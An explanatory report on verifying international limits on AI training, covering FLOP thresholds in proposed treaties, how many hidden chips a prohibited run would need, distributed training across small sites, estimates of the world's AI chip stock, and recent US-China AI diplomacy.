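# Existing AI chips and the verification of international limits on AI training

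## Limits on AI training and the chips that already exist

An international limit on AI training would be an agreement among states to ban building AI models above a certain size, or to allow it only under supervision. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several proposals, mostly out of concern that more powerful models could help people make weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight of the more detailed ones. Such proposals largely rely on controlling the specialised computer chips used for training. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but they would have to find the millions already sold around the world.

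### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they repeatedly pass data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the parameters slightly. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, which is the whole process that produces one model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine.

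AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors specialised for this arithmetic. The best-known is Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so that a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. The size of a training run then follows from four quantities:

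total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is always below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If utilisation stays the same, half as many chips running for twice as long perform the same total FLOP. A limit in FLOP therefore does not translate into a fixed number of chips, and how many hidden chips would matter depends on how long their owner could run them unnoticed.

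A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which an agreement prohibits or monitors a training run. Some proposals set two thresholds, a lower one above which developers need a licence or must accept monitoring, and a higher one that nobody may exceed. Some also limit the speed of a whole cluster, in FLOP/s, whatever it is running. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give figures, and the thresholds for outright bans in those four differ by up to a factor of 1,000.

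### Why verification starts with chips

Training also needs algorithms and data, but a developer can copy these in moments and keep them anywhere. Chips are physical, so inspectors can place controls on them more easily. This is the main reason Harack, Trager and colleagues built their schemes around hardware in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford. AI chips also outperform other hardware at training by a wide margin, and they are expensive. Anyone who buys thousands of them leaves invoices and shipping papers, and needs a building with a large power supply and cooling to run them.

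Few companies make AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production. China complicates this because it is building up its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks that industry is probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even so, an agreement that didn't monitor Chinese factories would miss some chip production from the start.

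Chips are an imperfect proxy for the capability of the finished model, which is what worries the drafters. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer FLOP, so a threshold that is adequate in one year may be too high a few years later. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume both rapid algorithmic progress and distributed training with little loss of efficiency, so that their conclusions hold even if both happen. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis, and it remains an open question whether a violator could use those instead.

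### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper whose lead author is at the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two checks. One covers declared computing, which is computing that a state has itself reported. For this check, the verifier must confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For a training limit, this means confirming that a reported run used the reported number of FLOP and stayed below the threshold.

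The other check is for unreported large-scale computing. An operator could hide an extra job among the reported ones in a known data centre. The computing could also take place in a hidden data centre, or across scattered chips that together are enough for a violation.

Ruling out undeclared training runs is harder than confirming declared ones. To confirm a declared run, inspectors can examine the chips, the records and the model itself, but inspecting declared data centres cannot establish that no undeclared ones exist. Harack and colleagues list this uneven burden of proof, in which a state has to show that something does not exist, among the basic difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

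Inspectors have faced the same problem in nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how most of the world's states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the material at declared sites and investigate suspected undeclared sites with help from national intelligence services' tips. The agency's original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments responded by strengthening the system considerably. Baker finds no known major failure under the strongest arrangements now in wide use. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because he knows of a few attempted violations at most, and undetected violations would not be in the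 record.

### New production and existing stock

The search for undeclared computing depends heavily on when the AI chips were made. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime for new chips that they consider technically sufficient today. Inspectors would track every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. States would refuse transfers out of the regime by default and stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. If this failed, the parties could halt all AI chip production, because so few factories are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal and commercial objections, though a halt to production would raise many of both.

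Koopmanschap and Barten use the research group Epoch AI's count of about 20 million existing chips, meaning those made before an agreement takes effect. Some have changed hands, and no treaty body recorded where they went. Even government records give only a partial view. A committee of the US House of Representatives revealed in November 2026 that Washington had approved almost 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies over six months, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). But approvals don't show how many chips were delivered, and Bessent said the same month that Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, had been scarce.

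Other chips may have reached China without a licence. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, smuggled some of them to China. The company denies wrongdoing. Any owner who obtained chips in breach of export rules would have a reason to leave them off an official inventory.

Inspectors also cannot check most existing chips remotely. Baker and colleagues note that some security functions are already common in AI chips, but a rival government would need versions it could trust even if the chip's manufacturer or owner were determined to cheat. Engineers still have to develop those versions, and chipmakers then have to adopt them.

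If new chip production is under control, a hidden stock cannot grow, so the verifier needs to search for hidden facilities only once, when the agreement begins, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. The stock will also shrink over time as chips break down. But the remaining chips can do more as algorithms improve. Suppose a state conceals a cluster that is too small for a prohibited run when the agreement is signed. If the parties later lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, the same cluster may be big enough, and the verifier will have to search again, this time for smaller clusters that are harder to find.

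Existing chips thus leave a gap in a training limit, which has four parts:

- The baseline declaration, the first inventory of AI chips that a state hands over, may be incomplete. The state may be lying, or it may not know about every chip on its own territory.
- Most chips on the inventory lack governance hardware, the built-in or attached features that would let others check or limit where and how a chip runs. Inspectors have to rely on other methods or on retrofits, meaning equipment or software added later.
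- Retirement, the verified removal of chips from use, is slow, and a chip remains usable until somebody destroys or permanently disables it.
- Undeclared stocks may be large enough for a prohibited training run.

Missing entries in a baseline matter more when the threshold is lower. A few hundred unaccounted-for chips are a record-keeping problem under a high threshold but could be a violation under the strictest proposals.

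### What the main studies assume

The literature on verification is only a few years old and treats existing chips in quite different ways. Baker's 2023 nuclear study considered only one technical route for AI, which was to build mechanisms into cutting-edge chips. He argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable challenges would fall to a level that states had managed in the nuclear case. His plan did not cover chips without such mechanisms, although he said that commodity chips must not offer loopholes. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, by Wasil and colleagues, followed in 2024. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it covers facility inspections, monitoring by satellite and of power consumption, financial intelligence, whistleblower protection and a registry of chip locations. Inspections and satellite monitoring can work with chips of any age, but a registry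 can only list chips that have already been found.

By 2025 the proposals had become more concrete. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would use special-purpose verification hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can run confidential tests. A state could then keep using its existing chips, with new equipment around them.

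Baker and colleagues considered only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. They set out six largely independent layers of verification: security functions in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Owners could retrofit versions of the taps and sensors to existing chips, but chips with weak built-in security might need replacing. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared, and it states that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are closest to ready, but how well they work depends on the loyalty of the people involved in a violation.

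Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, took a harder line. In addition to a catalogue of verification mechanisms by Scher and Thiergart, they published a draft treaty in 2025. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, states would gather AI chips into monitored facilities and switch off any hardware whose use they could not verify. Monitoring would apply to clusters as small as 16 H100s. This largely removes the problem that existing chips lack governance hardware, since inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without relying on the chip. But it depends heavily on states first finding all the chips.

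Koopmanschap and Barten examined that step in July 2026. They assume that most existing chips will enter the regime through declarations and that detection must find the rest. They conclude that detecting hidden capacity is the task most likely to become unworkable as the threshold falls, because small clusters look like ordinary commercial buildings from outside. They also found that the eight earlier proposals focused more on chips already under control than on chips outside it. Their evidence comes from open sources, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than Koopmanschap and Barten suppose. They do not model how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, which would probably be the hardest part of an actual negotiation.

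### Where the diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in the autumn of 2026, but not limits on training. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two sides had just held an AI dialogue, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. During Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House did not define what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

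By mid-November the incident channel was not yet working. Officials still relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side put this into a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held its own session in November. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at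 the G20 summit in Miami.

Meanwhile, US chip policy became less cooperative. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump said he would accept selling China no chips at all. According to VOA, he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which is hard to reconcile with inspectors counting chips in American data centres.

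Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November a group of Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) through the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises exchanges between AI scientists. The paper examines how the two states could turn general aims for AI governance into specific claims that the other side can check. It discusses verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and describes some of the available mechanisms as more mature than others. It leaves the choice of arrangements acceptable to both sides to further research and testing, and to discussion with the authorities and companies that would have to carry them out.

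## How many hidden chips a prohibited training run would need

An undeclared stock of chips breaks a training limit only if its owner can finish a prohibited run before somebody finds out. Solving the equation for total FLOP for time gives:

training time = threshold in FLOP / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty sets stricter limits than any other detailed proposal, which makes it the hardest to verify. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only if they reported them beforehand and inspectors approved. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

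A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, which is further training of a finished model, and applies to every model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had openly released the parameters of many of them. No treaty could undo these releases, but it could forbid people to change the models substantially.

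Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous model, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as a main reason for setting its thresholds low. The ban begins a little below the estimated FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the cost would not deter a government or a large company. The lower threshold of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident.

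In their example, Scher and colleagues assume H100s that store each number in 8 bits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in this format, or about 10^15 at the 50% utilisation they assume. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 11,600 chip-days. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that owners could leave undeclared under the draft, would need about two years, and a thousand would need about 12 days.

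The table gives the same calculation for other stocks and other thresholds.

| H100s | Electrical power | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19 kW | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | 120 kW | 28 hours | 116 days | 32 years | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 116 days | 1.6 years |
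| 100,000 | 120 MW | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | 58 days |

The last column represents xAI's Grok 4. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would be 100 times larger than Grok 4, the largest run when the article appeared. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) reported that frontier training runs were growing about fivefold a year, so the largest runs of 2026 may well be several times bigger than Grok 4.

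The shortest times in the table are theoretical. Adding chips lets a developer process more data between parameter updates, but beyond a certain amount of data the returns diminish sharply. Nobody could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP on 100,000 chips in two minutes.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That is 1.2 kilowatts per chip, and the power figures here are scaled from it. Epoch AI's figures for newer Nvidia servers work out to about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. A stock that could break a 10^24 ban in 12 days therefore draws about as much electricity as 1,100 homes.

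The limit on post-training is easier to break than the main one. A violator who starts from a published model needs only 10^23 FLOP to cross it, which takes 100 H100s about 12 days and 16 H100s about ten weeks.

### Precision, utilisation and older chips

Scher and colleagues call their parameters "realistic but optimistic". At the 30% utilisation Epoch AI assumes for a large run, every time in the table would be two thirds longer. The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which many developers still use for part of the work, so using them would double the time. If both apply, 16 H100s would need 6.6 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but 1,000 would need only 39 days. The less favourable assumptions therefore make the smallest clusters less of a concern but matter little for larger ones.

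A violator could not bring its operation count under the limit by choosing a different number format, because the draft treaty counts operations either as the chip performs them or converted into 16-bit equivalents, whichever total is higher.

Many existing chips are slower than the H100. The A100, which Nvidia sold before the H100, performs 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from MIRI. The study does not list the A100 among the chips that can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers. An H100 is therefore about three times as fast as an A100 when both use 16-bit precision, and about six times as fast if the H100 switches to 8-bit and the A100 stays at 16-bit. A thousand hidden A100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 74 days at 50% utilisation.

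Chips need memory to hold the model and intermediate results, and some older chips have as much as newer ones. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes, the same as an H100, which gives it about three times as much memory relative to its speed. Google's TPU v6e is nearly as fast as an H100 but has only 32 gigabytes. Memory seldom decides whether a violation is possible in a single building, where many chips can hold a large model between them. It matters more when the owner spreads chips over small sites, so MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding a limit on memory to the draft treaty's limit on speed. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, would also need monitoring. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret run over many sites and requires five times as many sites.

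Older chips also tend to have slower links to each other, which lowers the utilisation term in the formula. Epoch AI's 30% may therefore be more accurate than MIRI's 50% for a hidden stock of chips of mixed ages.

### How long a violator could wait

A violator can make up for a small stock by training for longer, but only up to a point. When chips and algorithms improve quickly, a long run falls behind a shorter one that starts later with better tools. Rahman borrows a formula for the longest run that makes sense, which Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2022:

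longest sensible run = 1 / (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

The formula uses continuously compounded yearly growth rates. At the recent pace, each year chips deliver 1.37 times as many operations per dollar, algorithms become three times as efficient and spending on the largest runs increases by a factor of 3.5. The longest sensible run is then about four and a half months. Rahman assumes much slower yearly growth under a treaty like MIRI's, at 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which raises the limit to 740 days.

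The number of hidden chips a violator needs depends on how long it can train. In four and a half months, it would need about 85 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 8,500 to reach 10^26. In 740 days, it would need 16 and 1,600, respectively. An agreement that slowed AI progress would give a violator more time and so cut the number of chips it needs to about a fifth.

Every extra month also gives staff another chance to inform on the project and foreign intelligence services more time to find it. Rahman concedes that two years may be generous to the violator. A six-month run would need about four times as many chips as a two-year run, which is feasible under a 10^24 ban but far harder under a 10^26 one.

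### Splitting a run among many sites

The calculations above assume that the chips work as well together as they would in one data centre. A state that wanted to hide them might spread them over many buildings. Harack and colleagues made the pessimistic assumption that this would reduce efficiency only slightly, in which case inspectors would have to check small data centres as well as large ones. Later evidence supports this assumption for some arrangements and contradicts it for others.

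*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The difference matters because training normally depends on fast connections between chips. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then combine their results before the next step. Modern data centres have links of 400 gigabits a second or more for this traffic, while a household can typically upload about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take 5,000 years to train over household connections using the normal method.

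Researchers have found ways to send far less data between sites. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before the sites combine their results. The loss of quality was small in their experiments. Later methods also compress the data that the sites send.

Splitting a training run across a few large, well-connected sites barely slows it. Epoch AI analysed a run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The split would add at most 5% to the training time, and the network would cost less than 1% as much as building the data centres. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts in total, too much to hide, but the calculation shows that distance alone would not prevent such a run. Scher and Thiergart consider a case closer to a covert programme, with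 one model trained across 20 data centres of 5,000 H100s each. They assume, without measuring it, that the split makes the run 30% more expensive, and judge that a state determined to cheat could easily pay that.

Google has since tested slower connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that can mix different kinds of chips and keeps going when some fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used this version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and matched the quality of training at one site. The experiment used only four sites and a model that is small by current standards.

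As the number of sites grows, their copies of the model diverge more, and combining them wastes more of the computation. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continues, each doubling of the number of sites raises the computation needed by about 14%, and 10,000 sites would need six times as many FLOP as one data centre.

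Rahman modelled the case that would best hide a violator. Each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second, and the run can last up to 740 days. The table compares his results with the number of H100s that the simple formula gives for one building over the same period.

| FLOP to reach | Efficiency of the split run | H100-equivalents, split among small sites | H100s in one building | Single-site run that would give equal quality |
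|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.80 | 32 | 16 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 0.37 | 540 | 160 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 0.39 | 75,000 | 1,600 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At 10^24 FLOP the violator loses a fifth of the computation and needs two small sites. (The last column gives 1.3 × 10^24 because the split run slightly overshoots its target.) At 10^25 the hardware costs $31 million, about three times as much as it would in one place. At 10^26 the violator needs nearly 50 times as many chips as it would in a single data centre, at a cost of $3.8 billion. The efficiency of 0.39 accounts for only a small part of that gap. Most of it probably comes from chips sitting idle while data crosses slow connections, which Rahman's efficiency figure does not include. He notes that the increase is much smaller if the sites can be larger.

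Splitting a run also lowers the quality of the model. A small site has little memory, so the violator has to train a model that is too small for the amount of computation, and extra training brings diminishing gains. Rahman estimates that a split run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one from a single-site run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The split run would break the law at 10^26 without producing the capability that the drafters wanted to prevent. Rahman thinks this measure is too harsh on moderately overtrained models, since developers often overtrain on purpose to make a model cheaper to use.

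There is little experimental evidence behind these figures. Rahman fitted his main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, had 72.7 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It did better than some of his original assumptions. But Rahman also assumes the violator has enough fresh training data for the largest runs, tens of trillions of words and word fragments, which is more than developers have so far collected from the open web. Epoch AI's estimate does not independently support Rahman's, because both draw on the same 2025 experiments by Charles and colleagues.

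Even with this uncertainty, the pessimistic assumption looks close to right for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, where two small sites are enough and the loss is modest. It also holds for a few large sites with fast connections. For a ban at 10^26 FLOP, it greatly underestimates how hard it is to use very small sites, so a violator would probably use fewer, larger ones.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, needs less communication between chips than ordinary training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a small undeclared share of a country's computing may therefore matter more than its size suggests, but that checks accounting for more than 95% of the computing on declared chips would remove most of this advantage. The essay originally treated it as an open question whether such checks could be ready at short notice. A later addition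 says they are probably feasible, although nobody had yet demonstrated them at the required accuracy.

### Algorithmic progress

The pace of algorithmic progress determines how quickly a FLOP threshold becomes less effective. MIRI's researchers and Rahman use an estimate from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. MIRI writes that more recent data seem to show a much faster trend, but gives no figure. Rahman assumes a factor of 1.5 for a world in which a treaty partly succeeds in restricting AI research.

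If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a run at MIRI's monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP would produce, after a little more than four years, what takes 10^24 FLOP at the start of an agreement. This would take about 11 years at a factor of 1.5 and two years at a factor of ten. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

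Hidden chips can train more capable models over time because their owner benefits from published improvements in algorithms. Suppose someone conceals 100 H100s, which need 116 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 13 days after two years. Scher and colleagues argue that, to guarantee the same limit on capability, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large as the year before, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. They therefore propose restricting AI research as well as training, and allowing only approved techniques in monitored runs.

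Restrictions on algorithmic research would have to constrain the same state that is hiding chips, and researchers can keep new ideas secret more easily than they can hide a data centre. The alternative is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, which would mean searching again for smaller stocks of chips.

Some limits do not erode in this way. Scher and Thiergart point out that more efficient algorithms also help developers with large clusters, who may keep their lead over anyone with a small one. An agreement that aimed only to supervise the most capable models of the day could therefore keep monitoring the biggest users of computing, but one that aims to keep anyone from reaching a fixed level of danger has to lower its limits as the computing needed to reach that level falls.

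### Strict and high thresholds

The number of chip-days needed rises in proportion to the threshold, so a limit of 10^26 FLOP can hold with 100 times as many hidden chips as a limit of 10^24, if the violator has the same time. Suppose inspectors accounted for all but one in 10,000 of the roughly 20 million existing chips, and the missing 2,000 were as fast as H100s. In one building, those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in six days but would need about 19 months to reach 10^26, and a single informant could expose them during that time.

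A few dozen chips forgotten in a university storeroom could in principle be enough to violate the strict limit within a year. The same chips would need many decades to violate the high limit, so inspectors could concentrate on stocks of thousands of chips. MIRI likewise notes that 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24 FLOP.

A limit of 10^26 FLOP is easier to verify, but it permits more training. By Epoch AI's estimates, which Rahman reproduces, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, so the limit would have stopped neither. It would also allow far more capable models as algorithms improved. MIRI therefore accepts the harder problem of verifying a lower limit. It writes that a monitored cluster size of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable", and relies partly on the fact that such a cluster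 would need two years for a prohibited run, an unprecedented length that might give the violator away.

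## Counting the chips already made and those no one can place

To judge whether a state could hold back enough chips for a prohibited run, a verifier needs to know how many AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Chipmakers do not publish complete sales figures, so researchers have to estimate. Epoch AI produces the most detailed public estimates.

### From company accounts to a number of chips

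Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter. This revenue was $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024 and $102.3 billion the following year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains how its researchers use this revenue to estimate how many chips were sold. They first split each quarter's revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They then divide each model's revenue by an average price taken from press reports and analysts.

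Estimates of how many chips Nvidia has sold depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from the H100 and its close successor, the H200, which comes to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each but 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million of these chips and 3 million of its newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% above Huang's first figure and 15% below his second.

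Other chipmakers disclose less. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. To estimate how many TPUs Google buys, Epoch AI divides its estimate of what Google pays Broadcom, about $12 billion in 2025, by an estimated price per chip. It calculates that price by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of silicon, memory and packaging. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

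Such methods can produce large errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the number of Trainium2 chips, Amazon's main AI chip, at 2.5 million, largely on evidence from two big data centres. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

Epoch AI then converts chips into H100-equivalents, using each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, a Trainium2 as two thirds of one, and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, as about a quarter. This overstates what the A100 can do in training, because the A100 reaches its top 8-bit speed only with whole numbers.

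A complete estimate would also subtract chips that have failed or been scrapped. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* skips this step because sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. It estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about half of them in 2025 alone.

### What the figure of 20.2 million counts

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owning company and found 15% in identified facilities. The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, where they are in H100-equivalents, not chips.

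Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Its *Methodology* for chip ownership gives about 850,000 for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and 550,000 for xAI, which brings the total for the seven companies to 15.7 million.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
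|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together | 9.3 million |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.12 million |
| All other owners | 3.36 million |

Inspectors would count physical chips, and that number differs from the number of H100-equivalents. A stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents, for example, may be only 4,000 Blackwells. Nvidia's 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips, roughly 4 million recent TPUs, 1.4 million Trainium2s and 1.25 million Huawei chips add up to about 13.7 million physical chips. That total leaves out A100s, AMD's chips and the weaker versions that Nvidia made for China.

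Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million H100-equivalents, Trainium2 for about 0.9 million and Huawei for about 0.7 million. Most of the remainder, roughly 14 million, is Nvidia's. Nvidia's lead is a little smaller in recent sales. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, puts Nvidia at 65.5% of 4.5 million H100-equivalents and Google second with 976,000.

Nobody has published a comparable split by country. Epoch AI tracks the nationality of the chips' owners but not the chips' location, according to its *FAQ*. American companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent computing power outside China. Companies also use chips they don't own. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, but it rented nearly all of them. A state's declaration would therefore have to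 cover chips on its territory, whoever owns or rents them.

The 15% figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, is out of date. That figure covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, when the world total was about 15 million. The same sites would make up 12% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The largest is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*.

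### The balance

The number of chips that public sources cannot place follows from a simple subtraction:

unplaced chips = chips made − chips retired − chips located

The table applies it to the stock at the end of 2025. The ranges are deliberately wide because they are calculated as if all the errors point the same way.

| Term | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 million | 19.2 to 22.2 million |
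| Retired | 0.3 million | 0 to 1.5 million |
| Located | 8.9 million | 5.9 to 13.3 million |
| Unplaced | 11 million | 4 to 16 million |

The lower end for chips made allows for another mistake like the one Epoch AI found in April 2026. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other owners" category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026). The upper end allows for makers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Intel, Cerebras and Microsoft, whose chips it thinks account for less than 10% of the world's stock.

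The estimate assumes that all the chips Nvidia sold in 2022 have been retired. Nvidia's revenue of $11.3 billion that year would equal sales of about 900,000 A100s, or only 0.3 million H100-equivalents. If the chips sold in 2023 had also been retired, the total would be about 1.5 million.

The number of chips located is the least certain part of the calculation. Epoch AI's estimate for a single data centre can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the range applies that error to all 86 sites at once. The 44% located is also a share of the larger stock of September 2026. If makers had kept shipping at the pace of late 2025, that stock would have reached about 34 million chips, and the number unplaced would be closer to 19 million than 11 million.

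Most unplaced chips are probably in ordinary data centres that researchers have not mapped yet. Even if every located chip belonged to the five big American companies, 5.4 million of those companies' H100-equivalents would still have no known site. The mapping depends on owners not hiding their data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes a search that starts with company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts, then turns to satellite images and building permits.

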